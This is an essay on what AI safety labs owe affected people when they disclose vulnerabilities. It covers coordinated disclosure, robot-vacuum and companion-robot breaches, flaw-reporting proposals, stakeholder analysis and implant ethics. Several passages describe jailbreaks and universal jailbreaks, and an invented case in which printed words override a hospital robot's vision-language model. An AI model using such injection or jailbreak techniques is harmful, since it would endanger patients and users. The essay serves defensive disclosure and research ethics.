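# What AI safety labs owe the people affected when they publish vulnerabilities

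## What labs disclose and how disclosure can hurt people

Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about a weakness in a system so that they can repair it or protect themselves. Software security researchers have developed customs for it over several decades. AI safety research labs, which test AI systems or use AI to test other systems for dangerous weaknesses, now apply those customs to chatbots, robots, medical devices and the software that runs much of the internet. A lab's report often leads the system's maker, whether a company or a volunteer project, to fix it. The same report can give an attacker a method, or frighten someone out of using a machine that was helping them. The ethical question is what the lab owes the people affected, most of whom have never heard of the lab.

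Suppose a lab buys two robot vacuum cleaners and finds that a credential copied from one will operate the other. The lab can stay silent, tell the maker privately, warn the public that the product is unsafe without explaining how to break into it, or publish everything, including working code. An independent researcher known as tokay0 faced this choice in 2026 with vacuums from the American company SharkNinja. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a digital certificate taken from one Shark vacuum could send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud service. tokay0 gained remote control of a second vacuum he had bought for the test, and the same access exposed live cameras, stored home maps and Wi-Fi passwords on models that had them. Over 24 hours of monitoring one region, he counted more than 1.5 million serial numbers, about 674,000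 of which returned a reply linked to the command feature. No public evidence shows that criminals used the weakness, but the households that owned the vacuums could not have known about it or fixed it themselves.

### Coordinated disclosure

tokay0 told the maker first and published later. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure: the finder informs the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The period of agreed secrecy is the embargo. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has brokered such disclosures since 1988, as CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* recounts, and CERT/CC divides the process into six phases:

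1. Discovery: a researcher finds the vulnerability.
2. Reporting: the researcher sends a report to the maker or, if necessary, to a third party who coordinates.
3. Validation and prioritisation: an analyst checks the report and ranks it against others.
4. Remediation: the maker develops and tests a remedy, ideally a software patch.
5. Public awareness: the public learns of the vulnerability and the plan for dealing with it.
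6. Deployment: the remedy goes onto the systems in use.

With the Shark vacuums, publication came before the patch. SharkNinja acknowledged the report in March 2026 (CyberInsider, 2026) but did not release a patch within the standard 90 days, and tokay0 published a technical analysis on 13 July. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, dates the patch to 20 July, so the vacuums were still open to attack for a week after the analysis was published.

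The 90-day limit is a convention. Alias Robotics, which specialises in robot security, sets out the same rule in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*. It notifies makers at once and shares details after 90 days, or sooner if a fix appears. Any such limit rests on the assumptions that the finder can identify a maker, that the maker can produce a patch, and that users will install it. If one of these is wrong, the embargo keeps people from learning about the vulnerability without giving them the repair that was supposed to justify the delay.

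Robots meet these conditions unevenly. SharkNinja repaired its cloud service, so owners had to do nothing. Unitree dealt with a Bluetooth weakness in its G1 humanoid partly in the cloud and partly through new firmware, which protects only the machines that receive it. Spain's cybersecurity agency described three serious weaknesses in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, and knew of no solution. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of such cases. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that the group had confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of its 255 robot-specific records, or about half, against 90% for AI software. The true figure for robots could be higher because some makers may have patched quietly, but a fix that nobody can confirm is of little use to owners.

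### Why AI strains the procedure

A programmer can fix a missing password check by rewriting a particular piece of code, but a machine learning model's behaviour comes from its training, and there may be no such line to change. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that a repair may require retraining the model, altering its architecture or redefining its purpose. Flaws are also harder to identify. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email is of little use unless it reveals an easy, repeatable way around the filter. The finder needs statistics to show a flaw in cases between those two. Many models also run as closed services whose version users cannot see, and outsiders cannot reproduce a problem once the company has changed the model.

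The assumption that the maker can be identified fails in a different way. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which reaches people through several model versions and modes, a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. To repair a fault, a developer needs to know which of these the finder was using, but most reporting forms identify the system only by the model's name. The same fault often exists in rival models. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder must notify each company separately, on forms that range from 7 to 53 fields.

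Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure documents. Vulnerabilities that vendors defined by traditional security goals were in scope in 91% of cases, compared with 27% for jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) and 17% for hallucination (when a model states falsehoods as fact).

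Researchers disagree about how well AI vulnerabilities can be patched. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, concluded in an early brief that machine learning patches often fix only part of a vulnerability and either cost money or reduce performance. Its analysts therefore expected responsibility to shift towards users, and wanted disclosures to inform users as well as makers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more hopeful. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit safety lab that tests models before release. They reject Google's position that such problems need long-term work, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

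Their own evidence suggests both views are partly right. Research by one of the pair combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. A company can block the technique a lab reports and its model can still be vulnerable to the next one. The end of an embargo on a jailbreak therefore means less to the public than the end of an embargo on a software bug.

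### Vulnerabilities and flaws

Much of what safety labs find involves no attacker. The security field's vulnerability catalogue covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that gives a distressed person bad advice can do serious harm without affecting any of these. To cover such cases, Cattell and colleagues proposed the wider term "flaw", meaning any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Intent is the model's stated purpose and intended uses, and scope is the boundary of its operation, including its known limitations.

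One of their examples is a model that an independent auditor certified as free of demographic bias but that turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. Although no one has broken into the model, members of that group still need to know about the bias so they can change how they use it, and the maker needs a chance to correct it.

A single product can have both kinds of problem. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a talking companion robot with a server vulnerability that let a researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, read 13 million conversations and rewrite a robot's memory. When a reporter asked the robot whether it shared what it heard, it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." The robot gave this false assurance without any attacker's involvement, and a list of security vulnerabilities would not include it.

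Cattell and colleagues modelled their remedy, coordinated flaw disclosure, on the existing procedure for vulnerabilities. Makers would extend the model card, a standard document describing a model, to state the model's intent and scope. An automated process would help reporters reproduce and verify problems, and an independent panel would settle disputes. A maker could still exclude most flaws by describing the intended use narrowly enough. A further mechanism partly addresses this by widening the scope to include common uses the maker did not foresee. In their 2026 survey, Longpre and colleagues rely even less on the maker's documentation. They define a flaw as anything that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

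The most developed plan for handling flaws comes from Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 specialists in software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy. They make three proposals:

- Researchers should file standardised flaw reports and follow agreed rules of engagement. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, explain that a report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policies it violates and, for faulty outputs, give figures on how often they occur.
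- Makers should run disclosure programmes of broad scope, modelled on the bug bounties that pay researchers for reports, with a legal safe harbour. A maker would promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless there was evidence of a breach of its rules.
- The field should build shared infrastructure to carry each report to everyone with a part in the remedy. Longpre and Appel call this a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would also set the length of the embargo for sensitive flaws.

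FLARE-AI, a tool that several of the same people released in 2026, puts some of this into practice by letting a finder send one report to several companies and registries. These plans would save finders much work and get flaws fixed sooner, but they do less for the people a flaw may harm. Longpre and Appel list data providers, developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies as the first recipients, with the broader public following "eventually", after a delay.

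### Three routes to harm

Attackers may use what a lab publishes. CERT/CC warns that knowledge of a vulnerability can increase an adversary's advantage when deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, have no remedy. Anyone can use a jailbreak posted on social media until the company blocks it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Attacks on household robots do less harm but affect people in their homes. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities and used them to shout slurs and chase pets, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*.

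A flaw may also hurt people while the lab says nothing. Eiliko's database held more than 31,000 profiles of children, and their families could not protect them from an exposure they did not know about. Some of this silence is required by contract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons bind participants to secrecy, in Anthropic's case even after the company has resolved the problem.

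Keeping a weakness secret protects people only as long as nobody else finds it, which is becoming harder to count on. Azdoufal had earlier stumbled on a way into thousands of DJI robot vacuums, and Fortune (2026) reported that with a few keystrokes he could open live camera feeds and draw up floor plans of strangers' homes. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* adds that AI coding tools make it easier for people with little technical knowledge to exploit such faults. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) presents cyber policy specialist Melissa Hathaway's argument that advanced models now find exploitable weaknesses so quickly, and on such a scale, that they upset the old balance between finding weaknesses and fixing them.

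How individuals and institutions react to a disclosure can also harm people. A patient who reads that hackers could reach a medical implant may refuse one that would have kept them alive. In 2026, the US government shut down access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, after an alleged jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as narrow. It is hard to judge from outside whether the shutdown prevented more harm than it caused, but customers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak also lost access.

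Steps that reduce one of these harms can increase another. A long embargo keeps the method from new attackers but leaves users exposed to anyone who already has it. A public warning before the fix lets people unplug the robot but also shows attackers where to look.

### The Menlo Report and how researchers use it

Security researchers have had a set of principles for such conflicts since 2011, when the Menlo Report adapted older American rules for biomedical research to research on computers and networks. Computing research moves faster than medical research and at a larger scale, and it can harm people who never took part in a study. The report's four principles are respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. The US Department of Homeland Security has since marked it as archived without replacing it, but security conferences still refer authors to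 it.

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) measured how far researchers apply these principles. The team read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 for signs of each principle, and interviewed 24 researchers.

| Principle | What the team looked for | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Informed consent | 89 |
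| | Protection of vulnerable people | 11 |
| Beneficence | Balancing or reducing risks against benefits | 159 |
| | Confidentiality | 110 |
| Justice | Fairness and equity | 18 |
| | Compensation of study subjects | 79 |
| Respect for law and public interest | Compliance with laws | 56 |

The team found no discussion of ethics in 839 of the papers. Most of those were theoretical, or proposed designs and tools without reporting a specific vulnerability, so the number is weak evidence of negligence. The remaining papers are more informative. Authors mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities in 257 papers, but very few considered fairness or the protection of vulnerable people. Telling the maker had become more routine than thinking about everyone else. Published papers may understate how much thought went into them, since authors have limited space and abandoned projects aren't published.

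In the interviews, researchers mostly described ethics as weighing harm against benefit, and many relied on instinct, experience or what an adviser had taught them. University review boards gave limited help because they oversee research on human subjects and often lack the expertise to judge technical work. Sri Ramulu and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tested, without the developers' consent, whether they could slip vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A review board decided the study did not involve human subjects, and the paper was withdrawn after an outcry.

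The interviewees had particular trouble working out whom their research affected. Some could not find the developers of a piece of open-source software, let alone its users. Another said of experiments on live networks that "you don't know who's using it" and that researchers have to guess at the effects. Stakeholder analysis, which means systematically listing everyone a decision affects, is meant to replace some of that guesswork.

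## Who counts as affected

For one year, authors at a leading security conference had to write such a list. USENIX, the association that runs the conference, had encouraged them in 2025 to consider "the full spectrum of stakeholders". For the 2026 meeting, it required an ethics appendix based on a stakeholder analysis, unless authors justified another approach. They had to explain how the research might have affected each party, how publication might affect them later, and why they had decided to go ahead with both. Harm included violations of rights, such as studying data that people expected to stay private, even if nobody suffered a tangible loss. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

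For 2027, USENIX no longer requires the appendix. It still strongly encourages one, but expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis. The rule never applied to labs that publish on their own websites, but the method behind it is still useful to anyone who has found a flaw and doesn't know whom it could hurt.

### Building the list

Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, set out the method for authors who had to meet the 2026 rule. They define a stakeholder as any person, group or institution that can affect a system, its development, its operation or its analysis, or that any of these can affect. Direct stakeholders take part in the research or deal with it in some way. Indirect stakeholders feel its consequences without any such contact. Their typical project has these:

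- Direct: study participants, operators of the system, maintainers of its software, people whose personal data the study uses, and the research team.
- Indirect: end users, vulnerable groups, attackers, other researchers and technologists, public and private institutions, and the public at large.

The labels "direct" and "indirect" describe how close a stakeholder is to the research, which is a poor guide to how badly they could be hurt. A programmer who receives the bug report is a direct stakeholder, while a patient injured by the faulty machine is an indirect one. Davis and colleagues also apply the labels inconsistently. In a worked example about software that connects small devices to networks, they class attackers as direct stakeholders in the text and as indirect in the summary. This inconsistency does little harm as long as the list of stakeholders includes attackers.

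A lab preparing a disclosure can adapt the method into four steps:

1. List everyone who builds, runs, maintains, uses or works near the system, and everyone whose data it holds.
2. Follow the consequences outward, to the people who depend on those already listed and to other products that share the system's parts.
3. For each group, ask separately how the flaw, its publication and the response to it could do harm.
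4. Start again with the longer list.

Davis and colleagues recommend identifying stakeholders more than once because the dealings between stakeholders often reveal others. They schedule one round when a team sets its goals and another when it plans the work in detail. A lab that finds a flaw by accident has missed both rounds, so it needs to hold one before it contacts the maker.

The guide's worked examples all come from its authors' own papers. The examples about software flaws mostly name only general groups such as "end users", which are too broad for a machine that moves among people.

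### A hospital delivery robot

Suppose a safety lab tests a hospital robot that carries medicines and linen. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, decides what the robot does next. The lab finds that certain printed words can override the robot's instructions when its camera sees them. The robot may then leave its route or stop giving way to people. The company that trained the model also licenses it for a warehouse cart and for a phone app that describes surroundings to blind people.

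The case is invented, but real hospital robots have had serious vulnerabilities. Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes five critical ones in Aethon's TUG robots, which deliver medicines and supplies at hundreds of hospitals. An attacker could have filmed patients, viewed medical records and crashed the robots into staff, visitors and equipment, according to HIT Consultant (2022). The US health department's alert, *ICS Advisory* (HHS, 2022), located the problem in older versions of the server that controls the robots. After a coordinated disclosure, Aethon patched the fleet at each customer hospital. Aethon knew who its customers were, and the fault was in its own software. In the invented case, the fault is in a model that other companies also use, and the robot's maker may not know who they are.

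The lab first identifies the nurses who load the robot, the technicians who repair it and the managers who bought it. It then traces the consequences further and adds patients, who could be waiting for a medicine or standing in the robot's way, and the cleaners and visitors who share its corridors. It also adds everyone the robot's cameras have recorded, and the users of the cart and the app.

Publishing an attack that needs only a printer could help someone carry it out, because the attack is hard to describe without giving it away and a hospital lets strangers walk in. The response to publication could also harm people whom the vulnerability itself does not affect. If the hospital switches off its robots, nurses have to make the deliveries themselves, and patients on wards that never used a robot may wait longer for care. Blind people would lose the app if the company withdrew the model.

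| Group | Harm from the flaw | Harm from publication or the response | Who can reach them | What could protect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Collision, late medicine | Slower care if the robots stop | The hospital | Staff who keep the robot away from them |
| Nurses | Collision | Extra errands | The hospital | Training, a stop button and permission to use it |
| Cleaners | Collision, perhaps when working alone | Missing a warning sent only to hospital staff | The hospital or a cleaning contractor | The same stop button, if someone shows them |
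| Visitors | Collision | Pranksters who copy the attack | Nobody individually | Signs, and routes that avoid public corridors |
| People on recordings | Strangers watching the footage | Appearing in the lab's evidence | The hospital, in some cases | Deletion or blurring |
| Users of the other products | A false description, an unsafe movement | Losing the product | The companies that sell it | A repair to the model, or a separate warning |

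People who are easy to identify are not always easy to protect. The hospital knows a sedated patient by name, but the patient can't act on a warning, so someone else has to. The hospital can't list next week's visitors, but it can protect them all by keeping the robot out of the entrance hall. The app's users could be messaged through their accounts within an hour, but only if the lab learns that the app exists. Only the model's developer is sure to know which companies license it.

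The lab has to find someone who can reach or protect each of these groups, and notice when no one can, but it does not have to contact everyone itself. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes eventual public disclosure as the accepted way to inform everyone affected. It may be the only way to inform former visitors who want to know whether the robot filmed them.

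### Bystanders

People who use a chatbot have usually accepted its terms of use, even if few read them, but a visitor who meets a robot in a corridor has not agreed to any terms. Neither has a pedestrian who passes a police robot dog, and the pedestrian is less free to object.

Researchers who study robots in public places have had to decide what they owe the people their work affects. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes an experiment with two robotic rubbish bins in New York plazas. Hidden operators steered the bins while the public assumed they moved by themselves. The team sought consent afterwards from people who had engaged with a robot, but not from passers-by caught incidentally on camera. The team feared that advance notices would keep some people away and attract others who came only for the robots. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) reports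 a similar study, approved by a university ethics committee, in which researchers blurred the identifiable features of passers-by.

That is a reasonable compromise when the worst likely outcome is a few seconds of unwanted video. It doesn't entitle a lab to assume that people nearby have accepted the risk from a robot with a known flaw, since they can't weigh a danger they haven't heard of. Some can't tell what kind of machine is approaching or read a printed warning on the hospital door. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments, found that these bystanders needed more information than robots usually give before they felt safe near one. It also recommends telling blind bystanders about a robot's sensors in an accessible form.

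Physical injuries can also be permanent. A company can reset a stolen password or correct a false answer, but an elderly patient who breaks a hip may never walk unaided again. Someone who faces a small chance of such an injury therefore counts as affected, even if the same chance of a wrong answer from a chatbot would not be enough.

### Machines that share a model

A printed phrase that misleads a model may mislead every robot running the same version, on the same day and in different buildings, whereas mechanical parts mostly wear out one robot at a time. A hospital's spare robot doesn't help with this problem if it has the same weakness. The people affected may be connected only by a supplier they don't know about.

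Robot companies have commercial reasons to share their technology in this way. In 2026 Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots on city pavements, bought Diligent Robotics, which makes a hospital assistant called Moxi. Serve's chief executive, Kashani, wrote in *Welcoming Diligent Robotics* that the company was extending its "autonomy platform" from pavements into hospitals. In Serve's announcement, Diligent's chief executive expected to build on AI already used in hospital fleets and to scale it faster. Neither statement shows that the two kinds of robot share a model, let alone a flaw. If they come to share a model, hospital patients could be among the people affected by a vulnerability that a lab finds in a pavement robot.

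A vulnerability in a model does not necessarily affect every product that uses it. The warehouse cart may have a separate sensor that stops the wheels whenever something is in front of it, regardless of the model's output. The lab therefore needs to ask the developer which products use the affected version and which of them have an independent safeguard. The answer may shorten the list considerably. Without that information, the lab has to rely on the developer to warn its other customers, and AI companies do not pass reports on by default, as the last section described.

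### Data subjects

Davis and colleagues count data subjects, the people whose personal data a study uses, as direct stakeholders. A lab can often name the dataset used in a conventional software study, but in an AI study it may not know whose data is involved, because the same person's information can appear in several places.

The hospital robot's cameras record people as it works, and the hospital or the maker may store the video. The model's training data may also include pictures of and text from people who have never been near the hospital. Models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training data, so a flaw that makes this one do so could expose those people. The lab usually has no access to the data, so it can't find out who they are. The lab's own video demonstrating the attack may show a patient in a hospital gown, and publishing it would itself harm that patient.

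A visitor in a robot's path can be an indirect stakeholder at first and become a direct one once the lab analyses the footage. In practice, the lab has a duty of care over the data, which it can fulfil without finding the visitor. It can test in an empty corridor, keep as little footage as possible and blur what it publishes.

Warning data subjects is harder because identifying them would require the lab to look more closely at material it should not have seen. The researcher who got into the Eiliko companion robot's database, which held tens of thousands of children's profiles, could have contacted families only by using the details the leak had exposed. The robot's maker already had those details, so it was better placed to warn them. In the hospital case, too, the lab should ask the hospital to identify the people on the recordings, and should give it no more footage than the task requires.

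### Equal exposure and unequal harm

People in view of the same corridor camera can face very different risks. If a stranger gets into the video feed, someone visiting a friend loses some privacy, but a woman hiding from a violent former partner may no longer be safe.

Security researchers use the term "at-risk users" for people whom an attacker is more likely to target or whom an attack would hurt more. Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: A Framework for Unifying At-Risk User Research*, reviewed 85 papers covering 31 categories of people, from journalists and refugees to children. ("SoK" is the field's label for a paper that systematises existing knowledge.) They found ten factors that increase the risk or the resulting harm:

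- Society: legal or political circumstances, oppression or stigma, and social expectations.
- Relationships: a personal relationship with the attacker, reliance on a third party for help, and access to other people at risk.
- Personal circumstances: prominence, lack of time or resources, unmet accessibility needs, and access to something sensitive.

These factors apply to staff as well as patients. Emergency department workers have access to medical records that attackers want, and they work under such pressure that they reuse passwords and bring unsecured personal devices onto the ward. Advice to change every password that night would be sound for an office, but emergency department staff might not follow it.

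The factors also combine. Older people with mild cognitive impairment forget passwords, so they share them with carers, which exposes them to a carer's mistakes or dishonesty. Survivors of partner abuse find it especially hard to protect themselves when they are also poor. The blind users in the hospital example have an unmet accessibility need and also depend on a third party, the app itself. A sighted user would notice that the app had described a moving robot as a parked trolley.

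Warford and colleagues studied threats to digital security, privacy and safety, so applying their factors to collisions extends their work. Their sources also came mainly from Western countries, especially the United States. They warn that a factor may still apply to a group even if no paper reported it for that group.

Publishing research can add to the danger. Bellini, Tseng and colleagues (2023) analysed 196 academic works for *SoK: Safer Digital-Safety Research Involving At-Risk Users* and drew on the experience of 12 experts, all co-authors. They found three common ways a paper could hurt the people it was about. Attackers might learn from it and adapt, readers might identify an anonymous participant, or the authors might misdescribe a group's needs and so encourage measures that do not work. Even a helpful guide can save an attacker the work of collecting the information. The harm can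 extend to members of the group who took no part in the study.

The hospital lab could make such a mistake while trying to help. It might note in its paper that patients on the dementia ward do not step aside for the robot, so that the hospital can decide where to act first. If the paper is public, an attacker would also learn where to hold up the sheet. The lab can put the detail in the hospital's copy and leave it out of the published one.

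Few researchers show in print that they have thought this through. Of the works Bellini and colleagues analysed, 53 reported no safety practices, 19 mentioned only approval from an ethics body, and 32 clearly explained what the researchers had done and why. Bellini and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have taken precautions they did not write down. Even so, a lab new to such work has few examples to copy. Bellini and colleagues' panel agreed that researchers should treat research as an intervention and assume from the outset that it will affect people, a starting point that suits vulnerability research well.

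### Where the list should stop

Each round of analysis can add more affected parties. The hospital's insurer may pay a claim, investors in the robot company may lose money, and readers in another country may decide they do not want robots in their hospitals.

Political philosophers have a similar difficulty with the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to the Roman maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately saw a problem. A Latin American friend had proposed, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because the results affected them so much.

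Robert Goodin gave the principle its most expansive form in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. A decision-making body cannot be made up of the people its decision actually affects, because its members must be chosen before it decides anything, and who is affected depends on what it decides. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. He accepts that this means nearly everyone in the world. He argues that including too many people does no harm, because those with no interest in the matter would vote at random and leave the result unchanged.

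*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* objects that if Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, the principle can no longer draw the boundaries it was supposed to draw. His reassurance about including too many people also fails for a lab, because everyone who hears of an unpatched vulnerability could leak it, and time spent on distant investors leaves less for patients.

Goodin's puzzle is useful for disclosure because the people a lab's decision affects depend on whether it publishes the method, publishes a warning or stays silent. A single list made before the lab decides will miss someone, so the lab should make one for each option it is seriously considering. The list for staying silent should include the people who would go on using the robot unaware of the flaw. The lab should also record anyone who benefits from the flaw, as some patients with medical devices do, because they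 would be worse off if it were repaired.

Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, narrows the principle so that it doesn't include the whole world. He counts effects on a person's essential interests in developing their abilities and governing their own life, and makes the strength of a claim proportional to the effect. Someone who loses food, shelter or security has a strong claim, while someone who cannot get a cinema ticket has a negligible one. Fung and Gray add that people can have influence without a vote. In a weaker version, decision-makers only have to review how their choices affect people, which is similar to a stakeholder analysis. A rival principle counts only those subject to a state's coercive power. Its boundary is clearer, but it would give nobody a claim against a lab, because labs don't coerce anyone.

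In the hospital case, severity, likelihood and dependence on the system should therefore limit who counts as affected. Severity should include how long the harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it. On likelihood, Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, distinguish people whom a decision actually, probably or possibly affects. A lab that included everyone possibly affected would have to include the whole world, as in Goodin's argument. On dependence, Hall and colleagues single out technologies that people cannot meaningfully opt out of, such as banking. A patient confined to a ward has as little choice about the robot, while a warehouse can go back to hand carts for a week.

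No formula combines the three. A lab should keep a cleaner on the list for a remote chance of a crushed hand, but not a newspaper reader who is almost certain to be mildly annoyed. Investors can lose a lot of money, but they chose the risk and can sell their shares. The blind users of the app stay on the list even if a false description is unlikely, because the injury could be serious and some of them may have no substitute for the app. A lab can reasonably stop looking when another round adds nobody whose inclusion would change what it publishes, when it publishes or whom it warns.

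The lab makes these estimates itself, and they will be least accurate for the people it knows least about. The auditor in the previous section certified a model as unbiased without examining the omitted group or assessing its risk. If the lab cannot say how often cleaners work alone beside the robot, it should ask the hospital or the contractor before taking them off the list.

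## Why a lab owes these people anything

A lab may owe nothing to a cleaner who works beside the hospital robot, even if the lab's decision affects her. When a new café takes customers from an older one across the street, few people think the new café owes the older one compensation. A duty needs a reason beyond the effect itself, and four reasons are plausible.

A lab should avoid contributing to harm. It contributes when its own test makes a robot hit someone, and it may contribute when it gives an attacker a method. To avoid this, a lab needs to test carefully and limit what it publishes. A lab that found a vulnerability without harming anyone and told nobody would fully meet this duty.

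A lab that did nothing to put people in danger could still have failed to warn them. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, imagined a man carrying a lighted candle into a room strewn with gunpowder while another man, who knows about the powder, says nothing. The silent man didn't scatter the powder, but he could have given a warning with almost no effort. Nix (2026) uses the example in *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* to explain the duty of easy rescue. For a lab, this duty means warning people whom its knowledge could protect.

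People also have a right to decide about risks to themselves, even if they decide badly. To respect that right, a lab has to give them the facts they need, and can't withhold those facts because it expects them to react foolishly.

Fairness concerns who bears the burdens. The philosopher Hausman (2007) points out in *Third-Party Risks in Research* that knowledge that does good on the whole can still benefit some people and harm others. If a lab gains a publication while patients on the ward wait longer for their medicines, the burden has fallen on people who may gain little from the work. Fairness requires the lab to reduce that burden where it can and to make an extra effort for people whom ordinary warnings miss.

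These grounds roughly match the Menlo Report's principles of beneficence, respect for persons and justice, but they can conflict. Warning visitors about the printed-text attack, for instance, could also help a prankster. If news of the flaw is about to leak and the lab has one afternoon to act, it might have to choose between helping the phone app's maker message thousands of blind users and tracking down the contractor that employs a dozen cleaners. Helping the app's maker would reach more people, but finding the contractor would be fairer if every earlier warning has also missed the cleaners.

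### An implant nobody can repair

In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), security researchers Kohno and Acar and moral philosopher Loh designed a case, Scenario A, in which the right to decide conflicts with avoiding harm. Their short article for USENIX describes it in the most detail.

A company makes a wireless implant that extends a patient's life by ten years on average. No other device of its type exists. The company goes bankrupt, leaving about 85,000 users in the United States and many more abroad, and doctors go on implanting the leftover stock. Researchers then discover a vulnerability that could seriously harm patients, and nobody can update the software.

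Kohno and colleagues add some assumptions to isolate the conflict:

- Nobody will ever exploit the vulnerability, even if the researchers publish it.
- Security researchers and the healthcare industry have nothing new to learn from it.
- Any group large enough to include all the relevant doctors would leak the news, so the researchers must tell everyone or no one.
- Most patients would rather not know.

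If the researchers publish, some patients will refuse the implant or have it removed, and will lose years of life. Others will keep it and live in fear of an attack that will never come. If the researchers stay silent, patients keep the benefit of the implant but decide whether to have it without knowing about the vulnerability.

A consequentialist judges an act by its results. Kohno and colleagues use utilitarianism, the version that measures results by people's well-being. They try several measures of well-being, and on every one the researchers should say nothing. Publication harms physical and psychological health because it shortens some lives and frightens other patients. It reduces happiness because of that fear and because a patient who gives up the implant loses ten years in which to be happy. It also does worse on preferences, since most patients would prefer not to know.

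A Kantian asks what the researchers owe each patient as someone capable of running their own life. Kohno and colleagues answer that patients have a right to informed consent and to act for themselves, which also underlies the warnings in television advertisements for medicines. Staying silent would violate that right, so the researchers should publish, even though most patients would have preferred that they didn't. Readers were split when Kohno and colleagues informally polled them on a version of the case.

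Both verdicts depend on simplifications that Kohno and colleagues acknowledge. In the utilitarian analysis, they judge only the single act and set aside rule utilitarianism, which asks what general rule would have the best results. If labs routinely hid whatever might frighten patients, nobody could take a lab's silence as a sign that a device was safe, and some patients might refuse safe devices. In the Kantian analysis, they treat duties as absolute, although many philosophers accept duties that give way to more pressing ones. Informed consent also may not cover a weakness that nobody will ever use. A patient about to receive a device from the leftover stock has a better claim to be told that no company remains to repair it, which is true whether or not anyone attacks.

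### Changing the assumptions

Suppose an attack is possible after all. Kohno and colleagues say that a consequentialist would then estimate its likelihood with and without publication and compare the total benefits and harms. Counting only years of life, publication does better if

years lost to attacks under silence − years lost to attacks after publication > years lost because patients give up the implant.

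If 1% of the 85,000 American patients gave it up and each lost the full ten years, they would lose 8,500 years in total. Publication would have to prevent more loss than that, and since no patch exists, it could do so only by leading patients or their doctors to take some other precaution. It might instead help attackers and add to the loss. The case for silence therefore holds even if there is a small risk of attack, but not if attackers already know the method and patients can do something to protect themselves.

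The Kantian conclusion is less certain. Kohno and colleagues note that if publication would lead to attacks on more people's devices, the researchers must consider those people's rights as well. The patients' right to know then conflicts with their right not to have others help an attacker, and a theory of absolute duties gives the researchers no way to choose. The researchers may not even know whether publication would lead to more attacks. Attackers might already have the method or be about to find it, and publication might make those who have it more comfortable using it.

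If the company is still in business and can issue a patch, the conflict largely disappears. Kohno and colleagues treat this as a separate case and conclude that both theories favour telling the company before the public. A short delay does patients little harm if nobody is exploiting the vulnerability, and they still learn the facts afterwards.

If doctors could tell patients without the news leaking, publication would not be the only way to respect patients' right to decide. Kohno and colleagues suggest that real researchers might work with healthcare providers on a less alarming message, or leave the decision to the US medical regulator, the FDA. Before implanting a device, a doctor could also ask patients whether they want to hear about remote risks.

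If most patients do want to know, a utilitarian who counts preferences would now favour publication, but one who counts years of life might not. The Kantian verdict stays the same because it never depended on what most patients want.

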